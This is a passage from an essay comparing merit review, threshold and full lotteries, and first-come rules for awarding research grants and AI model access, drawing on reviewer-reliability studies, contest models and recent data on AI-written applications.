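Once the reviews are in, the funder can use the model to calculate the expected value of every possible set of winners. There are finitely many sets, so at least one has the highest expected value. A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of the sets it draws from, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If three possible sets are worth 10, 9 and 7, an equal draw among them is worth 8.67 and choosing the first is worth 10. This holds whatever the reviews turn out to be, so some rule without a draw is always at least as good as any rule with one.

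The result holds for any way of valuing the winners by their true quality and for any amount of noise. Noise lowers the expected value of the best choice, but it lowers that of the alternatives too. If two sets of winners tie exactly, a draw between them doesn't change the expected value. A funder that wants to randomise therefore needs another reason, such as saving time or treating similar applicants alike. Heyard and colleagues, for example, expect the draw to avoid long panel discussions about nearly equal proposals, and some of the cost and bias that come with them.

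### Preparing for the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues also show when randomising does help. They assume that the funder can't assign probabilities and knows only an interval for each application's quality, such as the range between its lowest and highest scores. The funder can be sure which of two applications is better only if their intervals don't overlap.

If four applications have score intervals of 7–9 for A, 3–8 for B, 4–6 for C and 2–5 for D, then A is certainly better than C and D, but in any other pair either application could be the better one.

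Goldberg and colleagues' method, MERIT, sets each application's chance of winning to maximise the expected number of truly top applications that win, assuming the least favourable ranking the intervals allow. Suppose there is one place, and the intervals show only that the best application is either A or B. A funder that chooses A makes no correct choices if B is better. Giving each a one-half chance guarantees an expected 0.5 correct choices whichever is better, while any other split does worse in one of the two cases.

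With two places, A is certainly in the true top two, because only B could be better. The other member could be B, C or D. MERIT therefore gives A a place and draws the second winner from B, C and D with equal probability.

The next table compares this with three other rules. The first picks the two applications with the highest midpoints. The threshold lottery excludes applications whose whole interval lies below a pass mark, here 5.5, and gives the rest an equal chance. The Swiss method puts the funding line at the second-highest midpoint, which is also 5.5. The last two columns show how many of the true top two applications each rule is expected to select. The first of these columns assumes the least favourable ranking, and the second gives the average if every value within an interval is equally likely.

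| Rule | A | B | C | D | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest midpoints | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Threshold lottery | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| Swiss method | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| MERIT | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The threshold lottery does worst in both columns. One time in three, it selects B and C but not A, although A is certainly better than C. MERIT prevents this by requiring that if one application is certainly better than another, the weaker one can win only if the stronger one does too.

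MERIT has the best worst case, but choosing A and B has a better average. The difference is larger when there is only one place. If every value within an interval is equally likely, A is better than B 95 per cent of the time, yet MERIT still gives them equal chances because the size of the overlap between intervals doesn't affect its choice. That is sensible for a funder that has no idea of the odds. It seems too cautious for a developer handing out thousands of small credit grants, where one bad choice costs $1,000 and past applications could provide at least rough odds.

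The difference was smaller in Goldberg and colleagues' simulations. MERIT, the Swiss method and a ranking adjusted for strict reviewers all found about the same share of the best proposals when scores came from a model like the Swiss one. Ranking by raw averages did much worse. Under the worst-case measure, MERIT beat the Swiss method by up to 19 percentage points.

Adding places to a draw can also lower some applicants' chances, which they would have trouble accepting. In the four-application example, adding a second place lowers B's chance from one-half to one-third, because C and D enter the draw. Goldberg and colleagues found the same problem when they applied the Swiss method to real Swiss grant scores. Raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent.

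Small changes in scores can also matter too much at the edges of a draw, even though the draw is meant to make them less important. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested both methods on real reviews from two machine-learning conferences. Changing a single review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

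One proposal is a Clipped Linear Lottery, in which an applicant's chance of selection rises steadily with the score between a floor and a ceiling. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the chance might be twice the score minus 0.6. A score of 0.4 then gives a 20 per cent chance and a score of 0.7 gives 80 per cent. Applicants who score below 0.3 are rejected, and those who score above 0.8 are accepted. The funder chooses the slope, with a steep one coming close to merit review and a flat one close to a full lottery. This rule still loses some expected quality compared with taking the top scores, but it limits how much one reviewer's mood can change an applicant's chances.

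### What else a lottery needs

The simplest additional premise is that the scores are nearly worthless. *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) describes experts as "little better than a random selection process" at predicting which proposals will succeed. If that is true of a programme, its reviewers add almost nothing, and the cost of review is reason enough to use a lottery. But this claim is much stronger than the claim that reviewers often disagree, and it needs evidence about how projects turn out.

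Casadevall and Fang also suggest that bias may be the best argument for a lottery. Unlike noise, a bias that reviewers share doesn't average out as more of them are added. But biased scores still select better projects than chance does, on average, if they are positively correlated with value. Unless the bias is strong enough to eliminate that correlation, the bias argument for a lottery rests mainly on fairness to the people whom reviewers mark down.

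A shortage of reviewers is a different reason to hold a draw before review. Suppose the developer has 1,000 applications and can get only 1,000 reviews. It could review every application once, or discard half at random and review the rest twice. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average of m reviews has a reliability of m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one review. At r = 0.2, the average of two reviews has a reliability of 0.33. Reviewing every application once then gains 0.70 standard deviations, and reviewing half of them twice gains 0.67. At r = 0.1, both gain 0.49. At lower reliabilities, holding the draw first gains slightly more.

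Such a draw therefore sacrifices almost no quality when single reviews are poor, and it can spare the losers from writing a full application. The German fund that Luebber and colleagues studied works this way. In 2024 it drew 500 names from 5,792 short expressions of interest, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues put the cost of the whole process at 8.4 per cent of the money awarded, against an estimated 26.3 per cent if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. But with equally reliable reviews, choosing the best 152 of 461 proposals improves quality a little under half as much as choosing the best 152 of 5,792. Luebber and colleagues point out that a funder could use part of the saving to give each remaining proposal more reviewers.

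An opening draw could do more if overload makes each review worse. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) models a journal or conference where errors grow with the reviewers' workload. Rejecting papers at random before review removes some good ones but makes reviewers more accurate about the rest. The result depends on how steeply errors grow. In most of the paper's examples, rejecting a tenth of the papers at random cuts the error by 57 per cent. Spreading the same number of reviews over the remaining papers would cut it by only about 5 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement must come from less hurried reviewers. The mechanism is plausible for a programme that receives thousands of applications a month, but the size of the effect is a guess because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, there is little data for calibrating the model.

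Tie-break lotteries need much less support than any of these. The one in the first table loses less than 0.02 standard deviations of quality per project, so even a modest benefit can justify it, such as saving a panel an afternoon of arguing over applications it can't tell apart. A threshold lottery that passes 60 per cent of applications loses more than half of the gain from reviewing, and a funder should be able to explain what it gets in return.

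## How applicants respond to each rule

A threshold lottery may make up for some of the lost quality by saving applicants' time. The calculations so far treated the applications as fixed, as did Goldberg and colleagues' proof that a funder with a full probability model never needs to draw lots. But the selection rule affects whether researchers apply and how long they work on their applications.

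### Competing on polish

In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model a grant competition as a contest in which applicants work to outscore one another. They count time spent on proposals as lost research, except where the writing improves the idea, because funders want good research and proposals only help them find it.

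Suppose ten researchers want two places, and their projects are worth $1,000, $900, $800 and so on down to $100. Reviewers choose the two strongest applications, and anyone can strengthen an application by working on it longer. The third researcher would spend up to $800 worth of time to get in, so the top two must each spend about that much to stay ahead. Together they use up about $1,600 worth of time to get access for projects worth $1,900.

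Now suppose the reviewers pass five applications and draw two of them at random. Each of the five has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so a place in the draw is worth only $200 to the sixth researcher, whose project is worth $500. The top five can keep the sixth out by spending about $200 each. The two winning projects are together worth $1,600 on average, which is $300 less than before, but the applicants spend $600 less in total.

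In Gross and Bergstrom's general version, a researcher whose project has scientific value v chooses the strength of the proposal, x, to maximise

(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, c(v, x) is the effort of writing it, and k is the share of that effort that the researcher recovers because writing sharpens the idea. The private reward for winning, such as prestige or promotion, is v₀. In a threshold lottery where a fraction q of proposals pass and a fraction p win, the first term is multiplied by p/q, so researchers gain less from polishing their proposals.

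They prove that the research value and the waste per award then depend only on q, the share of proposals that pass. A lottery that passes 45 per cent of proposals and funds 15 per cent is therefore as efficient, per award, as a merit competition that funds 45 per cent. In their baseline example, project values run from 0.25 to 1. If reviewers judge perfectly and merit review funds 15 per cent of proposals, the formulas give an average winning project worth 0.81. Applicants lose 0.63 per award in writing proposals, which leaves a net gain of 0.18. Under the lottery, the average winner is worth 0.66 and applicants lose 0.38, which leaves a net gain of 0.28. With a private reward of 0.25, merit review wastes 0.85 per award, more than the average winning project is worth.

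Gross and Bergstrom chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Assuming perfect judging also overstates the waste. When reviewers can't tell one strong proposal from another, merit review selects projects less well, but applicants have less reason to polish their proposals, which saves some effort.

### When the time saving is smaller

Writing a proposal can improve a project, but in this model that doesn't help merit review. If researchers recoup a third of their effort, the top two in the ten-person example spend $1,200 each instead of $800, and still lose $800. The conclusion changes if the first hours of writing are much more useful than the last. Someone planning an experiment has to work out how many prompts it needs anyway, so dropping this from the application saves no effort. A short plan may therefore be worth requiring even when a lottery decides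 who gets access.

The model also assumes that applicants know roughly their chances, which fits long-running competitions best. Developers seldom publish success rates for credits, so their applicants may be far from the model's equilibrium. Prestige probably adds little to a $1,000 credit grant, but it could matter much more for early access to an unreleased model, which nobody can buy.

Gross and Bergstrom argue that the prize and the odds determine how much effort applicants make, whatever the application format, and they cite two cases. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to a two-stage application partly to reduce work, but the total workload barely changed. In 2014, Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of its project grant application, but researchers spent more time on it.

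Applicants to the German lottery-first teaching fund also spent many hours on text that could not improve their odds. Luebber and colleagues found in a survey that a 1,500-character expression of interest took the applicant 6.1 hours on average, and collaborators another 4.6, although the foundation checked only formal eligibility before the draw. Over 5,792 valid entries, the total was about 62,000 hours, nearly twice the time that went into the 461 full proposals. Some of that time was planning that the winners needed anyway, and the estimate may be too high if the keenest applicants were more likely to answer the survey. Even so, a developer running a pure draw should ask only for what it needs to check eligibility.

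### Who enters

In the ten-person example, a full lottery beats both other rules. Nobody has a reason to polish their application, and two random winners have projects worth $1,100 on average. But this holds only if the same ten people apply. Suppose another forty people have no research plans and would get $100 worth of private use from a place. They won't spend $800 of their time on an application, or even $200, but they will enter a free draw.

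| Rule | Research value | Time spent | Net value | Net value with 40 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit review | $1,900 | $1,600 | $300 | $300 |
| Threshold lottery, five pass | $1,600 | $1,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Full lottery | $1,100 | $0 | $1,100 | $220 |

Gross and Bergstrom hold the pool of projects fixed, so their model can't show how a lottery would change that pool. They acknowledge that a lottery might attract people with unconventional views and discourage those who did well under the old system.

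Open entry to a lottery can waste a lot of time even if the form is short. Suppose 100 places are each worth $300 to a typical entrant, and the form takes $10 worth of time. People gain by entering until the odds fall to one in thirty, which happens at 3,000 entries. By then they have together used $30,000 worth of time, as much as all the places are worth. If the form takes only $1 worth of time, entries can rise to 30,000 and the total stays the same. But if only 700 people are eligible, they use $7,000 worth of time on the longer form and $700 worth on the shorter one. A short form therefore saves time only if something else limits the number of entrants.

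A lottery also rewards laboratories for entering several times. With 700 entries for 100 places, a laboratory with one entry has a 14 per cent chance. If five members each enter and other laboratories don't copy them, the chance that at least one wins is 54 per cent. Laboratories have more reason to do this when a place covers collaborators, as OpenAI's grants do, because one win can then give much of the group access. But if every laboratory submits five entries, each laboratory's chance falls back to roughly where it started. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes the same problem in merit review as the "Scientist's Dilemma". Each researcher gains by submitting more proposals, but a limit could save everyone the extra work without changing their chances much.

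The German foundation excluded identical or very similar entries from the same group. Its eligibility checks removed 241 of the 6,033 entries in 2024 (4 per cent), so blatant duplication was uncommon. Similarity checks will probably catch fewer duplicates now that software can reword an entry in seconds. A better defence is to verify identities, allow one entry per person, and count anyone named as a collaborator as having entered. A minimum quality bar would keep out people with no project, but would require some reviewing. Limits on re-entry make sense for recent winners and for applicants who failed the quality check, but not for those who only lost the draw.

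The strongest applicants have the most to lose from a draw. In Gross and Bergstrom's baseline with perfect judging, a researcher with the best possible idea gains 0.50 from merit review after subtracting the effort of writing, but only 0.25 from the threshold lottery. But the lottery cuts that effort by more than four-fifths, so entering is still a good use of time. Such a researcher might stay away if entering ruled out other applications, or if winning by lot carried less prestige. A well-funded laboratory might also buy ordinary access instead of entering, and little research would then be lost.

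There is little evidence so far that lotteries attract many more weak applicants. Reviewers of the German full proposals rated their quality at 45.9 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 0 (worse than expected) to 100 (better than expected), but Luebber and colleagues could not assess the proposals themselves. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) reports that British Academy applications grew by about 70 per cent under its lottery, and that reviewers in some trials saw no influx of weaker applications.

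### Which ideas get a chance

A selection rule also affects which ideas researchers get to try. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates this over 50 years of research. Each point on a map is a possible project, nearby points are similar projects, and height is the significance of the result. When a grant ends, the researcher tries to move to the highest neighbouring point and competes for funding with newcomers, who appear at random points. About one candidate in five gets funded. A completed project has no further value. Major discoveries make similar projects less novel but open new areas elsewhere.

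In Avin's simulation, the review panel funds the most significant projects it can see, but it sees only those within two steps of earlier projects. Avin bases this limit on evidence that reviewers' scores drop steeply when more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms are new to the literature. On large maps of possible projects, a full lottery produced more significant results than this panel because it sometimes funded projects the panel couldn't see. A mixed rule called triage, which gave half the grants to the best visible projects and half by lot to projects out of view, beat the panel even when reviewers could see four or five steps. An ideal panel that could see the whole map did best.

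The result therefore depends heavily on how poorly reviewers judge unfamiliar work. Candidates in the simulation also can't decide whether to apply, and they can't change their topic to please the panel. The simulation scatters newcomers across the whole map, which favours the lottery, because real applicants probably cluster around familiar topics and a draw can only select from the topics they propose. But if review also discourages people with unusual ideas from applying, the simulation understates the harm review does. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* describes a drawback of random draws, which give up some of the efficiency that comes from using past experience.

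A developer that awards thousands of small credit grants could copy triage by reserving some for a lottery among eligible projects outside its priority topics. If a programme has only a dozen places for deep access, each one filled at random would take a much larger share of the total.

### AI-written applications

All these rules work differently when a convincing application takes little effort to write. Four in five applicants to Innovate UK, Britain's innovation agency, now use generative AI to prepare their bids, according to Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*. This has made plausible bids much easier to write without reducing the work of assessing them.

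Application numbers are rising too. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes figures that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon gathered from 12 funders. Applications grew by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14 to 142 per cent. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, although the figures can't separate its effect from that of other causes.

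The European Research Council, which funds basic research, received 7,710 applications for its latest starting grants, 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). AI is only one possible reason. The council had also just extended eligibility from seven to ten years after the doctorate, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). That change can't explain why applications for its advanced grants, which support established researchers, rose by 37 per cent between 2024 and 2026, but tighter budgets elsewhere might.

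Some funders have responded by capping applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. NIH (2025) therefore limited each investigator to six a year. It also said it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. The preprint server arXiv has capped individual submissions too, as Jones reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (2026).

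A cap on applications per person does not limit how many people apply. NIH expected its cap to affect relatively few investigators. The European Research Council's 2027 programme, which includes the starting grants that drew 60 per cent more applications, allows only one proposal per person, according to the University of South Bohemia's *ERC announces important changes to the 2027 Work Programme*. Funders can instead cap applications per institution, but Salmon (2026) warns in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that this shifts selection work to universities and may add bias.

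AI may not save applicants any time, even if it makes proposals easier to write. If it reduces everyone's effort by the same proportion, applicants in Gross and Bergstrom's model use the saving to polish their proposals further. Merit review relies on weak ideas being harder to write up well, so it suffers if AI helps those ideas most. Proposals may also differ less from one another. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of US grant proposals and awards that linked the use of these models to more generic ideas.

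A larger pool gives reviewers more good projects to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications for 150 places, merit review with a reliability of 0.2 raised quality by 0.70 standard deviations. If applications rose by 57 per cent and the new ones were as good as the old, reliability could fall to about 0.15 without reducing that gain. But reviewing would cost about $785 per award, up from $500.

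Cheap AI-written proposals weaken a threshold lottery in much the same way, because reviewers still have to decide who passes. If AI could get the forty outsiders in the table past the reviewers for a dollar each, they would enter, and the rule would become a full lottery with the added cost of review. Polished writing can't distort a full lottery, but the draw still depends on limiting who may enter. For small grants, verifying applicants may therefore be more useful than reading their proposals closely.

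Funders could also use AI to screen applications. In a British call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half the applications before any person saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026), also in Times Higher Education, reports that the organisers agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash.

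In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) tested six open-weight models on 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Yusuf suggests using such scores to help find the weakest proposals, not to replace the panel. The models were small by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do better.

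UKRI plans to use in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. These would suit access to a model's internals, but would cost too much for a $1,000 credit grant.

### Racing for places

Under first-come, first-served, applicants compete on speed instead of polish. They can watch for the announcement, prepare their answers and apply as soon as the form opens, but this effort only moves them ahead of other applicants. Although a good idea makes a strong proposal easier to write, it doesn't help anyone submit a form faster. People who badly want access may try harder to be early, so the rule selects somewhat for demand, but it also favors people who live in a convenient time zone or aren't teaching when the form opens.

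Under a first-come, first-served rule, applicants have more reason to hurry when places go quickly. A day's delay hardly matters if places last a month, but if they run out in ten minutes, anyone who applies later gets nothing. AI agents can watch a page and submit a form immediately, so in a popular round the first hundred applications might arrive almost together. Network delays would then determine much of the order, and the rule would amount to a lottery among people with agents.

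The German teaching fund used first-come, first-served in 2022 and closed its portal after 600 proposals. Women made up 40.8 per cent of applicants and 38 per cent of winners that year. In 2024, under the lottery-first rule, they made up 45.1 per cent of applicants and 47.4 per cent of winners. The increase fits the idea that first-come, first-served puts off people with less free time, but it is weak evidence because the application process also changed in other ways. Applicants in 2022 had to submit a full proposal straight away, whereas later applicants needed only a short expression of interest to enter the draw. The foundation also added a second expert reviewer after 2022.

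A developer can remove the race to apply first by keeping the form open for a week and then drawing names from all eligible applicants. First-come, first-served makes more sense when there are enough places for nearly everyone likely to apply, as OpenAI may have hoped when it offered 50,000 grants in November 2026. Applicants can then get an answer at once, and few need to hurry.

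## Whether reviewers agree and predict results

A single review of a grant application has a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.3, and the average of four or so reviews about 0.5 to 0.65. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated these figures from four Norwegian funders' records of 134,991 reviews from 2013 to 2024. The reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 in the earlier examples are therefore realistic for one review and for the average of several.

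Reliability measures only whether reviewers agree, not whether high scores lead to better research, which is harder to determine. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree closely and still choose badly.

### Running the selection twice

The most direct test of a selection process is to repeat it with different reviewers. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) did this with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. According to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, they took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and copied the foundation's postal review system. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, report that the decision changed for a quarter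 of the proposals. Tossing a coin would have changed half the decisions, so the result lies midway between chance and perfect agreement. Harnad complains that the published account left out crucial details, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has run the same kind of test twice, on work much closer to what frontier model access supports. In 2014, the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, had two independent committees review 166 of the submitted papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers.

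Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. Neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same papers. The two committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers, and would have disagreed about 35 per cent if both had chosen at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

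| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only papers picked out for special attention) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (the actual rate) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The more selective the conference, the more the winners depended on which committee chose them. The top row is partly a special case, because the organisers also chose those papers for their interest to a broad audience. Still, a programme that accepts 7.5 per cent of applicants, as the Alignment Project did, should probably expect a second panel to replace well over half of its winners.

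This disagreement is a weaker argument for a lottery than it seems. The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a normal curve, two committees with that correlation will disagree about roughly half of the papers they accept, as these did. But by the formula for the gain from reviewing, each committee would achieve √0.59, or 77 per cent, of the gain from perfectly reliable scores. A list of winners can be half arbitrary and still much better than a random one, because many of the papers that drop out are replaced by others that are nearly as good.

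Some of the disagreements were close calls. The area chairs, who recommended the decisions, marked some of them as ones that could go the other way, and counting those as agreements lowers the rate of disagreement from 23 to 16 per cent. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Careless reading can't explain all of the disagreement. In a related survey, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

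### Panels and discussion

Graves and colleagues used the individual scores from a whole national funding round in 2009, in which 45 Australian panels of 7 to 13 members assessed 2,705 health research proposals. For each proposal, they drew new sets of scores at random from the real ones, to imitate slightly different panels, and checked whether it would win funding. Only 9 per cent of proposals always won, 29 per cent sometimes won and 61 per cent never did. Of the 620 proposals that the funder had supported, 59 per cent lost at least some of the time.

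The "sometimes" category includes proposals that crossed the funding line in only a few of the simulated panels, which makes the process look more random than it was. Panel members also heard the same discussion before they scored, which biases the result in the other direction, so Graves and colleagues expected two truly separate panels to differ more than their figures suggest.

An experiment with mock NIH panels supports that expectation. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so the members of a panel had converged on a view that other panels didn't share.

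Something similar may have happened at NeurIPS in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in a reviewer's adjusted score came from an opinion that the paper's other reviewers did not share. That implies a reliability of 0.5 for one review and 0.75 for the average of three. But the average scores of the two separate committees correlated at only 0.55, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one review. This kind of gap would appear if reviewers discussed a paper before settling their scores. A funder that estimates reliability from scores given after a meeting will therefore overestimate it.

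Changing the reviewers may not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that lasting differences between reviewers, such as strictness, accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Correcting for each reviewer's habitual strictness or generosity would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 per cent, so the adjustment that improved rankings in the Swiss simulation would have achieved little in Norway. Specialists in an application's topic disagreed 15 per cent more than general panel members. Reviewers assigned to read an application in depth disagreed 6 per cent less. To reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good, the funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, which is too expensive for an award of $1,000 in credits.

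Adding reviews helps only if reviewers are judging the same quality. The Volkswagen Foundation recently tried having applicants score one another's proposals, four or five each. Stafford, who worked on the evaluation, writes in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking. Averages of independent scores normally stabilize as reviewers are added, so the differences between proposals were probably too small to detect with any realistic number of reviewers. Stafford suspects that reviewers applied different standards, some caring most about methods and others about impact. If so, part of what the formula treats as error is disagreement about what research is for, and a funder could reduce it by telling reviewers what it wants.

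### Why strong applications are hard to rank

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the most pessimistic result. In this experiment, 43 reviewers rated 25 real proposals, and the estimated reliability was zero. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Other writers have cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

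But NIH had funded all 25 proposals, either at the first attempt or after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* that if a study includes only strong proposals, their quality varies less while the reviewers' errors stay the same size, so reliability falls even though the reviewers are no worse. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose one review has a reliability of 0.3 across all applications. Among the best 18 per cent, true quality varies only about a fifth as much, so the reliability of one review falls to 0.08. In practice the drop is smaller, because funders choose their top 18 per cent using noisy scores and some weaker applications get in. If a funder averages three reviews, the reliability of one review among the winners is about 0.19, which is above the 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.14 in Pier and colleagues' study.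 The narrower range of quality among funded applications therefore explains much of their result, though perhaps not all.

Erosheva and colleagues then looked at two sets of reviews that covered every application, good and bad: 2,076 from NIH and 72 from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Reliability was above 0.6 in both. When they kept only the top applications from the same data, reliability estimates of zero became quite likely.

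Reviewers at the Foundation Dam disagreed less than those at the other three funders in the Norwegian records, differing from an application's average score by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Yet their reliability was also the lowest, at 0.18, because the applications all received similar scores.

Reviewers seem to agree more readily about what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because far more of the scale lies below the funding line than above it, so two reviewers can both reject an application while differing widely about how bad it is. But a threshold lottery needs only a yes-or-no judgement.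 Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reaches a similar conclusion from 52 published experiments on peer review. He thinks peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

Reviewers can agree closely even in a competitive scheme. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that experts agreed closely about proposals for a group of European Union research grants, both before and after their meetings. The researchers suggest that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. But if nearly everyone gets a high score, close agreement may not help a funder choose, as the Foundation Dam's figures show.

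### Whether better scores lead to better results

The largest study of prediction is by Li and Agha (2015), whose paper is annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, its rank among the applications the same panel saw that year, with 0 as the best. They compared grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar publications, experience, earlier grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications.

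The difference in citations was about 20 per cent before Li and Agha controlled for past publications and other credentials, and most of it remained afterwards, so a simple rule based on CVs would have missed much of what the reviewers noticed. Scores were even better at predicting rare successes, which matters most if a few projects account for most of the value. A score 10 points worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent.

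Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in results. When a grant from the more productive half is compared with one from the less productive half, the more productive grant has the better score 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent produced no citations.

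Both results can be true. In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point was still associated with about 10 fewer citations, so the expected count for a grant at the 15th percentile was almost 100 lower than for one at the 5th. That is a large difference, since the average grant in the full data had 291 citations. Scores explain little of the variation because citation counts vary enormously between grants with the same score. Reviewers can therefore help choose a thousand projects even if they are barely able to predict how any one of them will do.

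Some of the difference in citations between grants with better and worse review scores may be due to when they were funded. Fang and colleagues note that recent grants have better scores because funding has become more competitive, and that papers now attract more citations than they used to. But Li and Agha compared grants from the same year and still found a clear relationship between scores and citations.

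Both studies also cover only a narrow range of scores, because they include only funded work. Excluding rejected applications is reasonable, since the money itself helps the winners produce more. But if scores and results followed normal curves, a correlation of 0.19 across all applications would shrink to about 0.09 among the top fifth, which is what Fang and colleagues found. With 150 places for 1,000 applicants, a correlation of 0.19 means that choosing by score would raise average later results by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with a lottery. This rough extrapolation suggests that merit review has a modest benefit over the whole range.

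Fang and colleagues propose that NIH identify the top 20 per cent of applications and then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. If NIH funded half of that group, choosing at random instead of taking the best scores would worsen the average winner's percentile by about 5 points. It would also lose roughly 8 per cent of citations by Li and Agha's estimate, or 16 per cent by the reanalysis. The proposal might not reduce reviewers' work much, because they would still have to read every application to find the top fifth.

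Conference papers avoid part of the problem, because rejected papers often appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Among these, review scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations after seven years (on a logarithmic scale). Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which would weaken the correlation, but only to about 0.15 if the relationship were equally strong throughout. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognizing strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

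This conflicts with Li and Agha's finding that NIH panels were best at telling apart the strongest grants. The reason is unclear. Panels that compare dozens of proposals in one field may judge the top ones better than three conference reviewers with a few papers each can. Or famous applicants may attract both high scores and citations in ways that the statistical controls miss.

Citations are also a poor measure of research value. Papers on popular topics or by well-known authors tend to be cited more, and if reviewers favor the same topics and authors, their scores will appear to predict quality when they predict popularity. The problem is probably worse for model access. A researcher who finds a way past a model's safeguards and reports it privately may do more good than one who publishes a widely cited benchmark, but citation counts would not reflect that.

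Review scores predict later results to some extent, and reviewers are better at separating weak applications from adequate ones than at ranking applications near a strict cut-off. This supports drawing lots among applications with nearly tied scores. It supports Casadevall and Fang's stronger claim, that experts do little better than chance, only when the applications have already passed a demanding screen.

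### Reviews by language models

Automated review could weaken the case for lotteries, because reducing the work of reading applications is one of the best reasons to use one. Yusuf's test of open-weight models on British applications gives some idea of how useful a model's scores are.

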